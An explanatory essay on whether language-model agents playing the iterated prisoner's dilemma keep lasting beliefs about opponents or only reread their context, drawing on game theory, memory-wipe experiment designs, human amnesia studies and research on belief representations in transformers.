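# Whether language-model agents keep lasting beliefs about opponents or only respond to their context

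## What a language-model agent carries from one move to the next

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent combines such a model with ordinary software that sends it prompts, stores its answers and carries out the actions it picks. Researchers have these agents play the repeated games that economists and biologists use to study cooperation, because agents increasingly deal repeatedly with people and with one another. In these games, an agent often retaliates against a player who has cheated it, and researchers disagree about why the retaliation continues.

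In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, play ten rounds against a scripted player. In each round, both players chose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect (take a private gain at the other's expense). The scripted player defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, got nothing, and defected in all nine remaining rounds. It never defected against a player that always cooperated.

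Suppose that after round 5 someone had deleted the line about round 1 from the text GPT-4 received. If only that line connected GPT-4 to the betrayal, it would have gone back to cooperating. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, assumes this explanation when it calls such retaliation "stateless" and unlike a human grudge. If GPT-4 had instead formed a view of the other player by round 5, it would have kept defecting even without the line.

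### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The game in this example is the prisoner's dilemma, which becomes the iterated prisoner's dilemma when the same two players meet round after round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the standard payoffs. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. (Akata and colleagues used 8, 5, 10 and 0, which puts the outcomes in the same order.) In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

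Repetition gives each player a way to answer the other's earlier moves. Four simple strategies come up throughout the research. Always cooperate and always defect pay no attention to the other player. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the match. Here is how each would fare over five rounds against a player who defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

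| Strategy | Moves in rounds 1 to 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | C D C C C | 14 |
| Grim trigger | C D D D D | 20 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 21 |

GPT-4's moves match those of grim trigger, a strategy that can deter defection, though it looks spiteful. Let δ be the probability that the match continues after any given round. A player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger opponent can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once can expect 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. Payne and Alloui-Cros ended matches after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The threat of lasting retaliation therefore makes cooperation the better choice at 10 and 25 percent, but not at 75. A player could adopt grim trigger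 for this reason alone, without any opinion about the opponent's character.

Grim trigger also needs very little information, only whether the other player has ever defected. A program can check the full list of moves before each turn, or it can set a flag after the first defection and never look at the list again. As long as the list stays complete, both programs make the same moves.

### One move, step by step

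Before each move, ordinary software assembles a prompt for the model. In the experiments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, the prompt contained the rules and payoffs, the probability that the match would end, the moves so far, and an instruction to give reasons and then a single letter, C or D. Akata and colleagues built their prompts in much the same way. For every completed round, their program added a sentence with both players' choices and points, and it put the question for the current round at the end.

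The model reads the prompt and writes its output as tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words or parts of words. Its context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one request can use, including the output. OpenAI lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ten rounds of a game take up a few hundred tokens, so if a round is missing from the context of a short game, the program left it out.

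The model calculates with two kinds of numbers. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every prompt and every user. The model uses these weights to compute activations, which are temporary values that depend on the current context. The activations could include an estimate such as "this player will probably defect" even if the model never writes it down.

The calculation gives a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce cooperation on one run and defection on the next. If a move changes after someone edits the record, that single change is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused it, and experimenters have to compare rates over many runs. Once the answer is complete, the program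 finds the C or D in it, works out the points, adds the round to its record and assembles the next prompt.

The model itself normally keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide for its Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, so the customer's program sends the full conversation each time. OpenAI likewise calls each request for text "independent and stateless". This is also true when the model runs inside an agent. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", so the program resends the instructions, every earlier message and every tool result with each new message.

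Both companies will also store a conversation on their own servers. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, while Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. Even when the company stores the conversation, the model still has to receive the old text to use it, and OpenAI bills the earlier messages in a stored chain as input with each new request.

The prompt cache is the one place where activations outlast a request. The service saves some of the activations from a long opening so that it doesn't have to process the same text again for every message. OpenAI describes these as key-value states, which let the model refer back to earlier tokens while it processes new ones. Normally, the cache adds nothing to what the text already contains, so it is not a hidden memory. Anthropic states that responses are identical with and without caching, and its cached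 entries expire after five minutes or an hour without use.

When the model processed round 5, the betrayal in round 1 was in its context, so its cached activations for round 5 could contain a trace of the betrayal. That trace might survive if a service deleted the text of round 1 but kept those activations. Anthropic and OpenAI prevent this by reusing cached activations only when the preceding text matches exactly, so the model recomputes everything after a change. Someone who runs a model on their own computer could keep the later activations, but that would be a different experiment, because the betrayal might still influence the model.

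### Four places for information about an opponent

Something about an opponent can last from one move to another in four places.

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Game log: the moves and points of both players | As long as the program keeps putting it into the prompt, usually one match | Whoever controls the program |
| The agent's own earlier text: reasons, plans, comments on its play | As long as the program returns it to the prompt | Whoever controls the program |
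| Memory store: notes or files outside the model | Across sessions, until someone deletes or overwrites it | The user or developer, and the agent itself if it may edit the files |
| Weights | As long as the same version of the model is in use | Only someone who can retrain or edit the model |

The game log is the easiest of these to control. Payne and Alloui-Cros showed their agents at most the last 20 moves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the history window, the number of recent rounds the agent sees, from 0 to 80 in games of up to 500 rounds. A log also contains the agent's own moves, which makes it harder to remove every trace of an opponent's move. Deleting the scripted player's defection in round 1 leaves GPT-4's own defections in rounds 2 to 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a record of past retaliation can itself lead a model to defect more, because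 the model continues the pattern in the log. An agent that keeps defecting after the deletion may therefore be continuing its own pattern, without any view of the opponent.

An agent's own earlier text can preserve a judgement after the evidence for it is gone. If an agent wrote "this player cannot be trusted" in round 2 and the program includes that sentence in the round 6 prompt, the agent will still see it even if the log of moves has been deleted. Whether to include such text is a design choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked their agents for written reasons before every move but left earlier reasons out of the next prompt, so the agents had to judge the opponent again from the moves. Some models also produce hidden reasoning, which some services drop between turns and others carry over. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code can replace the messages with a summary, which may well keep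 a conclusion but lose the events that led to it.

Anthropic tells developers that they may write the model's earlier messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore give an agent an invented history in which it forgave an opponent, or one in which it swore revenge, and compare what it does next.

A memory store works the same way over a longer period. Claude Code, for instance, reads files of standing instructions from disk at the start of a session. If such a file had a line about a dishonest supplier, that line would enter the context of every new session until someone removed it, even if nobody could find a record of the original dealings.

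An ordinary deployed model's weights do not change while it plays a game, so a betrayal in round 1 cannot have altered them by round 2. They can hold general tendencies, such as how readily the model forgives any opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave models from three companies the same prompts and found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation after exploitation more readily than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which in turn was more forgiving than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the prompts were the same, the difference most likely comes from the models, though their sampling settings differed slightly. Such a tendency affects how an agent reacts to a betrayal, but it contains no information about the player who committed it.

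### Belief, storage and persistence

The dispute over retaliation runs together three questions that need different evidence.

An opponent belief is an estimate of what kind of player the other is, or of what it will do next. The agent may state it, researchers may be able to read it from the activations, or behaviour may imply it. Payne and Alloui-Cros quote Gemini stating such a belief to explain a defection in the fourth round of a match. It said that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and seemed likely to defect again. GPT-4's nine defections are much harder to interpret. They earned it 90 points, where tit-for-tat would have earned 74, because the scripted player never retaliated. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, so it may have expected cooperation all along and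 taken advantage of it. But GPT-4 began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player could make mistakes, which suggests that how it interpreted the first defection also mattered.

Gemini could have derived its estimate directly from the log, in which case the estimate lasted only as long as the answer containing it. The estimate could also have been in a note that the program gives back to the model every round. Agents of these two kinds might play identically, and researchers could tell them apart only by reading or changing the prompt.

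Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included a conventional program whose belief about its opponent can outlast the evidence for it. This Bayesian player assigns a probability to each of four strategies its opponent might follow (the four in the table above) and adjusts the probabilities after every move. It then no longer needs the old moves, and its belief would stay the same if they were deleted. A language-model agent that works out its belief from the log of moves each time would lose even an accurate, detailed belief if the log were deleted.

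A grudge here means hostility towards a particular player that persists after the record of the offence is gone. The agent need not be angry, and the hostility can be stored anywhere, including in the agent's notes. An agent that retaliates because of a note reading "player B defected in round 1" is still responding to evidence, since the note is another copy of the record, but a note reading only "never cooperate with player B" can preserve a grudge. To test for a grudge, an experimenter has to remove every account of the offence, including any in the agent's own comments, and then check whether the agent treats player B worse than it treats a stranger.

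## When a lasting belief and a reread record predict different behaviour

An agent that works out each move by rereading the record can seem to have no strategy of its own, only a reaction to text. Game theorists would not accept that contrast. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a strategy for a repeated game as a sequence of functions, one for each round. The function for round t takes the outcomes of the t − 1 rounds before it and returns a move:

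move in round t = fₜ(outcome of round 1, …, outcome of round t − 1)

Each round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so a player in a ten-round game might have to move after any of 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories. A complete strategy gives a move for every history, including those that never occur. Always defect meets this definition by giving D after every history. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger base their moves on the history, which is necessary to reward or punish the other player. GPT-4's retaliation would therefore still be a strategy if it depended on the line about round 1.

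Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, applied this definition directly. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and three other models for a move in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times each. Apart from the rules, the prompt contained only one previous round, which the researchers had made up. GPT-4o always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after the other three outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

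These answers count as strategies in Rubinstein's sense, though that definition is easy to meet. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers whether the match had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending after each round. But if a match has any chance of ending, an opponent can score more against this strategy by playing a different one.

### Two ways to run grim trigger

Rubinstein represents a player as a Moore machine, a simple device from computer science. It has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. An output function gives the move for each state, and a transition function gives the next state from the current one and the other player's latest move. Grim trigger needs two states, here labelled "calm" and "angry":

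| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (start) | C | Calm | Angry |
| Angry | D | Angry | Angry |

The machine receives only the latest move, so its state has to hold anything it uses from earlier rounds. Rubinstein writes that a player's memory is "embedded in the name of the state".

A program that searches the full log for a defection before each move plays exactly as this machine does, because the machine is angry exactly when the log contains a defection. This is true before round 1, when the log is empty and the machine is calm, so both play C. If it is true before a given round, it is also true after that round, because the machine is then angry if it was already angry or the other player has just defected, and those are exactly the cases in which the log contains a defection. It is therefore true throughout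 the match.

Under Rubinstein's definition, the searching program and the machine are therefore the same strategy. But if someone deletes the defection from the log, the program goes back to cooperating while the machine keeps defecting.

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in its machine. Punishing a defection for three rounds and then forgiving it takes at least four states. Grim trigger, which punishes forever, takes only two, so permanent punishment is simpler to store than temporary punishment. An agent playing grim trigger can even tell from its own last move whether it is already punishing.

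GPT-4o's answers to Pal and colleagues imply that it would keep retaliating after the original defection had dropped out of its prompt. In a match where the other player defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on, and each prompt contains only the previous round, GPT-4o would defect in round 2 in response to the other player's defection. In round 3, the prompt would no longer contain that defection, but it would contain GPT-4o's own defection from round 2, and GPT-4o would defect again. The same thing would happen in every later round.

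### A worked example with beliefs

Suppose an agent is trying to estimate which of two types of opponent it faces. A hostile player defects in any round with probability 0.9. A reciprocator, who normally returns cooperation but sometimes slips, defects with probability 0.2. (A real reciprocator would react to the agent's moves, which this example ignores.) Before the match, the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the opponent being hostile, which gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1/4.

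Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise these odds. A defection multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a cooperative move multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. After d defections and c cooperative moves, therefore:

odds of hostile = 1/4 × 4.5ᵈ × (1/8)ᶜ

probability of hostile = odds / (1 + odds)

Three defections in a row raise the odds to about 22.8 and the probability to about 0.96. Now an experimenter deletes the whole record. An agent that calculates its belief from the log finds no defections and no cooperative moves, so its belief returns to 0.2. An agent that stored the result somewhere else still has 0.96. Here is what becomes of the two beliefs, depending on the opponent's next moves:

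| Moment | Belief recalculated from the log | Stored belief |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the wipe | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| After one new defection | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| After one new cooperative move | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| After two new cooperative moves | 0.004 | 0.26 |

An agent whose record is wiped goes back to its prior, the belief it had before the match. A language model's prior depends on its training and the instructions in the prompt, so a suspicious model may well defect against an opponent it has no record of. Defection after a wipe is evidence of a stored belief only if the agent defects more often than it does at the start of a new match.

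The example also shows how quickly the difference between the agents can disappear. Suppose both agents defect whenever they put the probability of a hostile opponent above one half. If the opponent keeps defecting, the agent with the wiped log cooperates once, raises its probability to 0.53 and defects from then on. Over ten rounds it defects nine times and the agent with the stored belief defects ten times, so an experimenter who looked only at the averages could easily miss the difference. If the opponent cooperates after the wipe, the agent with the stored belief defects for two rounds before it also cooperates. The first move after the wipe is the most informative because neither agent has any new evidence yet.

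A stored belief can change, as this one does after two cooperative moves, so long retaliation is poor evidence that an agent has a belief of this kind. GPT-4 kept defecting to the end against the scripted player that defected once, whereas either Bayesian agent would have defected in round 2 and cooperated again in round 3, when its belief had fallen to 0.12.

Shortening the record is different from erasing it. Against an opponent that always defects, a window of the last three rounds always contains three defections. The agent's belief is 0.96 in both round 4 and round 100, even though by round 100 it can no longer see the first 96 rounds. Those three defections are enough to keep it retaliating. A window of one round gives a belief of 0.53, which is still above one half.

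Shortening the log can distinguish a lasting belief from rereading only if the opponent's behaviour has changed. Suppose the opponent defects six times and then cooperates three times. The full record gives a probability of 0.80, but the last three rounds alone give 0.0005. An agent that rereads the log should then defect when given the full record and cooperate when given the short one, whereas a belief stored in round 9 would stay at 0.80 with either log.

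### Predictions for five kinds of change

In the table below, player B has betrayed an agent that normally cooperates with strangers. Each column assumes a different source for the agent's retaliation: the log of moves, the agent's own written comments, or some store outside the text the experimenter can edit.

| Change | Log of moves | Own comments | Store outside the editable text |
|---|---|---|---|
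| Full wipe: delete the log and the comments | Plays as in round 1 | Plays as in round 1 | Keeps retaliating |
| Partial wipe: delete the log, keep the comments | Plays as in round 1 | Keeps retaliating | Keeps retaliating |
| Shortened log: show three rounds, all with defections by B | Keeps retaliating | Keeps retaliating | Keeps retaliating |
| Falsified log: turn B's defections into cooperation, delete the comments | Cooperates | Cooperates | Keeps retaliating at first |
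| New partner: start a new log with a stranger, keep the comments | Plays as in round 1 | Depends on whether the comments name B | Cooperates with the stranger, retaliates if B returns |

Only the full wipe and the falsified log distinguish a hidden store from the log and the comments. The partial wipe distinguishes the log from the comments, but it cannot reveal a hidden store, because an agent that keeps retaliating may be rereading its own verdict in the comments. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), for instance, wiping both agents' memory ended their collusion in every model, while removing one part of that memory usually did not.

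Falsifying a log has an advantage over deleting it, because the prompt keeps its length and the round number still makes sense. The experimenter can also invent past defections for a player who has always cooperated, and an agent that depends on the log should then retaliate against someone who never harmed it. Pal and colleagues used made-up rounds, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both defected every time the prompt described a betrayal, so one invented line is evidently enough to produce retaliation. Their method cannot show whether an agent that has played through a real betrayal retains anything besides the text, because every question started from an empty context.

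The agent's comments make the effect of falsifying the log harder to interpret. If the falsified log shows only cooperation but the agent's own comment reads "B cheated me twice", its next move depends on which of the two it relies on. In the table, the comments are deleted along with the true log to avoid this problem.

Replacing the partner tests whether the agent's hostility is directed at a particular player. An agent might treat everyone worse after a betrayal, which would be closer to a bad mood than to a grudge. To check, the experimenter can have the agent play a stranger for a few rounds and then bring B back, with the log of B's moves still deleted. An agent with a grudge should treat B worse than the stranger, rather than treating both the same as it would in a general bad mood. Any log left in the prompt has to identify the players. If it includes B's defections and the program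 doesn't explain that the partner is new, an agent that only reads the log will punish the stranger for them.

### People who forget the cause and keep the feeling

Monoli and colleagues contrast retaliation by language-model agents with human grudges. Brain damage has caused something close to a memory wipe in a few people, and their feelings partly survived it.

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus is essential for forming lasting memories. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, five patients and five healthy people watched sad clips and funny clips, and took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended. They rated their feelings before the clips,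 right after them, after the memory test and about half an hour later.

The healthy participants remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients with amnesia. *Patients with amnesia still feel emotions, despite memory loss* (Medical Xpress, 2010) reports that a healthy person recalls about 30 details from each film, but one patient could not recall any. All five patients still felt the emotion afterward. *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* (Scientific American) reports that their happiness lasted about as long as the healthy group's, and their sadness lasted longer.

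Feinstein suggested that the sadness lingered because the patients could not work out where it came from. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, replied that the team could have tested this by telling the patients why they were sad. Only five patients took part, but Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, obtained a similar result in a study of 17 patients with probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people matched for age, sex and education. The patients' sadness lasted more than 30 minutes, even in those who remembered nothing of the films.

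The case of a patient known as Boswell comes closer to a grudge than a sad mood after a film does, because the mood has no particular target. Boswell had lost the hippocampus and surrounding regions on both sides of his brain, and could no longer learn new facts, including faces. Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, tested whether he could still learn to like or dislike someone. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) reports that over several days, one experimenter was consistently nice to him, another was neutral, and a third was curt and unfriendly.

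Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) describe the test in *Emotion-based learning*. After a week, Boswell saw pairs of photographs, each showing one of these people beside an unfamiliar face, and picked the person he would like best. He had no conscious memory of any of these people. If he had guessed, he would have picked each familiar person about half the time, but he chose the kind one nearly 80 percent of the time and almost never chose the unfriendly one. Because the alternative was always a stranger, his avoidance of the unfriendly person fits the definition of a grudge used here, if avoidance counts as hostility.

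Boswell was a single patient with unusually extensive damage. Johnson, Kim and Risse had earlier found much the same in a group of patients with Korsakoff's amnesia, a memory disorder. Olson and colleagues recount that these patients saw two men's faces and heard that one man had done noble things and the other immoral things. Between two hours and twenty days later, the patients remembered almost nothing about either man, yet 78 to 89 percent of them preferred the good one.

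Not every patient learns this way. Turnbull and colleagues also review studies of a card game in which players must learn which decks lose money over time. One patient with profound amnesia did as well as healthy people. But in another study only two of eleven patients developed a preference for any decks, and in a third none of five learned to favour the good ones.

The feelings persisted because the damage had spared whatever part of the brain sustains them. In Feinstein (2012), *Examination of the limbic system's role in emotional experience*, patients with damage only to the hippocampus recovered unusually slowly from an emotion, while patients with large lesions across several emotion-related regions returned to normal within 60 seconds. People can lose the record of an event and still have a second physical trace of it. An ordinary language model normally has no such second trace, so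 the human results give no reason to expect a grudge after a full wipe. By analogy with the patients, an agent that did hold one would be unable to report the offence but would still prefer a stranger to the player who committed it.

### What a sound test needs

Tranel and Damasio explain that they needed a patient as badly affected as Boswell because, in someone whose memory for facts is normal or only partly damaged, those facts will "contaminate the performance". Deleting only part of an agent's record creates the same problem. Even when both players' moves and the agent's comments are gone, the running score can reveal the betrayal, because an agent with no points after one round can infer that it cooperated and the other player defected. Anyone running a model on their own computer also has to clear the saved activations.

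The amnesia researchers tested recall to confirm that memory was lost, and experimenters can do the same with an agent. They can copy the agent's state just after the wipe and ask the copy what player B did in earlier rounds. The original continues the match without seeing the question, because the question might influence its play. If the copy describes the betrayal more accurately than it could by guessing, the wipe has failed.

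Deletion also changes things unrelated to the opponent. The prompt becomes shorter, the round number may no longer match the history, and the agent may conclude that a new match has begun with many rounds ahead. A sham edit, in which the experimenter removes an equal amount of text about a player who has always cooperated, helps separate these effects from the loss of the betrayal record. If the agent's play changes just as much in the runs with the sham edit, the loss of that record cannot be the reason.

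The experimenter should compare the agent's first move after the wipe with a baseline from new matches that have the same model, instructions, payoffs and chance of ending. For later moves, the opponent should follow a fixed script so that every agent receives the same new evidence. Otherwise a single defection, possibly due to chance, can start a new round of mutual retaliation unrelated to the original offence.

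Small differences take many runs to detect. Suppose an agent cooperates in 90 percent of new matches and in 80 percent of matches after a wipe. With 50 runs of each, this difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. An experimenter needs about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent probability of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level.

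A test that finds no grudge is convincing only if it would have detected one that existed. The experimenter can check this by running the test on an agent built to hold a grudge, for example one whose program adds "never cooperate with player B" to every prompt and keeps that line during the wipe. If the test misses this agent's hostility to B, finding none in other agents is little evidence that they have none.

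## The argument that strategy is only next-token prediction

Some researchers think that a language model cannot hold a belief about an opponent, whatever memory tests show. Monoli and colleagues call strategic behaviour in language models "an artifact of pure next-token prediction", with no layer of learned hostility between the text and the move. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further, denying that language models contain any beliefs. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warns more mildly that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are.

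Applied to games, the argument runs like this:

1. Training teaches a language model to predict the next token.
2. The model's output depends only on its weights and its context.
3. Its strategy is therefore only the continuation of a text, and it has no beliefs about its opponent.

Predicting the next token is only part of a language model's training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. The later stages reward answers that people prefer, which need not be the most likely text. Training in games against varied co-players could also teach a model to tell them apart.

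Even if a model had been trained only to predict text, it would not follow that its strategy is only next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal leave descendants, but describing the eye only in those terms would leave out that it forms images.

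The output of an ordinary call depends only on the weights, the context and the random draw of each token. Knowing this does not tell us what the model computes along the way. The Bayesian agent that recalculates its belief from the log also depends only on fixed numbers and the log, yet after three defections it calculates a probability of 0.96 that its opponent is hostile. To rule out a similar estimate in a language model, the argument needs the further premise that predicting a text requires no estimate of who or what produced it.

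### Predicting text from a hidden source

The hostile player and the reciprocator from the earlier example give a reason to doubt this premise. Suppose a program has to predict the opponent's next move, and let p be the probability that the opponent is hostile. The best forecast is:

probability of defection = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

This comes to 0.34 before the match and 0.87 after three defections. A program that always gives the right forecast has in effect calculated p, because anyone can work p out from the forecast. A sceptic could reply that the program has only made a forecast, and that calling the forecast an estimate of the opponent adds nothing. To answer this, we need a case where different beliefs about the source lead to the same next-token forecast.

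In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, only on next-token prediction. The training text came from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves among a few hidden states and produces a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so even one who knows exactly how the source works has to infer its current state.

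Their simplest illustration is a source that repeats three steps: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who arrives at an unknown point in the cycle gives each step a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The step that always produces a 1 is twice as likely to be responsible as the random step, so there is a 2/3 probability that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 probability that the fixed 0 does. The general rule for updating the belief after a token x is:

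η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from one to the other while producing x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Three short histories give these results:

| Tokens seen | Next step is the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the following token is also 0 |
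|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The rows have the same next-token forecast but differ in their beliefs and in the correct forecast one token later. A predictor that kept only its next-token forecast would soon make avoidable mistakes.

This reasoning applies most directly to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and have to carry everything they need in a fixed-size set of numbers. A transformer has access to earlier tokens, so it might compute each forecast afresh from them without representing a belief about the source. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is less conclusive for transformers, which is why their experiments matter.

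The main experiment used a source with three hidden states and three tokens. Because the probabilities of the three states add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded 64 activations for each input, used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of them that best matched the correct beliefs, and found the fractal in that slice.

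A regression with many inputs can produce a pattern that isn't there. To check for this, the researchers fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80 percent. The fractal also emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the regression put all the points at the centre of the triangle.

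Another experiment gives more direct evidence against this argument. The source produced two random bits and then a third bit that depended on whether the first two differed. An observer can have 36 possible beliefs about this source, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next token. Differences between the beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the corresponding distances between the transformer's activations, while differences between the next-token forecasts accounted for only 31 percent. The transformer had therefore learned to represent more about the source than its next forecast required. The researchers could read these beliefs only by combining activations from all the transformer's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.

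### How far the result carries over to language models

The two types of opponent fit the same framework, as hidden states that never change into each other. Shai and colleagues expect something similar when a language model processes text by different users, though they did not test this. The model would have to infer from the context both what kind of user wrote the text and what state that user is in.

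Their sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models use vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Ordinary text has so many possible hidden states that a language model could represent its beliefs about them only in compressed form, and nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for comparison. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear representation is not always necessary.

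Later work has extended the result without closing this gap. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks represent the same beliefs, and examines how transformers build them. Transformers use attention to combine information from earlier tokens, and the limits of attention give the intermediate layers a different fractal from the one in the final layer.

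Shai and colleagues also did not test whether their transformers used the beliefs. Better evidence of use comes from a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers could read the position on the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. But later studies found that it relied on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure. An estimate of an opponent might well rely on a similar collection of rules, and be good enough for common situations but unreliable in others.

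*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports that estimates of an opponent's strategy can be read from the activations of full-sized language models. So it is no longer plausible that next-token prediction by its nature excludes an estimate of the source of the text. This finding does not establish whether a particular agent retaliates because of such an estimate.

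### When an agent continues its own pattern

A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold, as Monoli and colleagues do, that an agent keeps retaliating because it continues the pattern of its own earlier outputs. The result of Shai and colleagues fits this explanation as well as the alternative. On the agent's turn, the next move in the text is the agent's own, so the hidden source the model estimates could be the agent rather than the opponent.

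The explanation accounts better for why agents keep retaliating than for why they start. In the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, agents that could see the history always cooperated in the opening round. After a single defection by the opponent, only about 4 percent of them cooperated, although they had only cooperated themselves until then. The answers that Pal and colleagues collected also count against the explanation for Claude Sonnet 4, which cooperated after its own defections whatever the other player had done. This evidence is limited, because a single previous move is hardly a pattern to continue.

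These agents were clearly responding to the opponent's moves, but a simple rule such as "defect if the other player just defected" would produce the same response without any estimate of the opponent. An experimenter could tell the two apart by inventing game histories in which the rule would lead to a different move than an estimate of the opponent would.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor game for this, because an agent that expects cooperation may defect to take advantage of it. It would be better to use a game in which a selfish player does best by matching the other. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 5 points and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that wants points should then cooperate whenever it puts the probability of defection below 2/3. With the two types of opponent used earlier, the predictions are:

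| Agent's last six moves | Opponent's last six moves | Agent continues its own pattern | Agent copies the opponent's last move | Agent estimates the opponent's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C | D D D D D D | C | D | D |
| D D D D D D | C C C C C C | D | C | C |
| C C C C C C | D D D D D C | C | C | D |

In the last row, the opponent has just cooperated, but its five earlier defections still leave a 0.98 probability that it is hostile and a 0.89 probability that it will defect next. An agent could also defect here by following a longer rule, such as "defect if the other player defected in most rounds". The experimenter could test for this by giving the agent a new kind of decision, such as whether to lend the same player money. The agent couldn't make that decision by continuing the pattern of its earlier moves or by applying a rule about when to defect, but it could still use an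 estimate of how likely the player is to be hostile.

Researchers who can access the activations can test this more directly. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. If a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers should be able to read this from its activations, and erasing the information should make the model choose wrong verb forms. To test an agent's estimate of its opponent, researchers would find where the activations encode "hostile", change this to "reciprocator" and leave the information about the agent's own moves alone. If the agent then cooperates more, it was using the estimate. An agent that uses the estimate should also encode "hostile" when it wrongly punishes a reciprocator, and correcting the activations should restore cooperation.

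### What would count as a belief

An agent following a rule that used everything in the record that helps predict the opponent would make the same moves as an agent that kept an estimate of the opponent. Whether the agent following the rule has a belief depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

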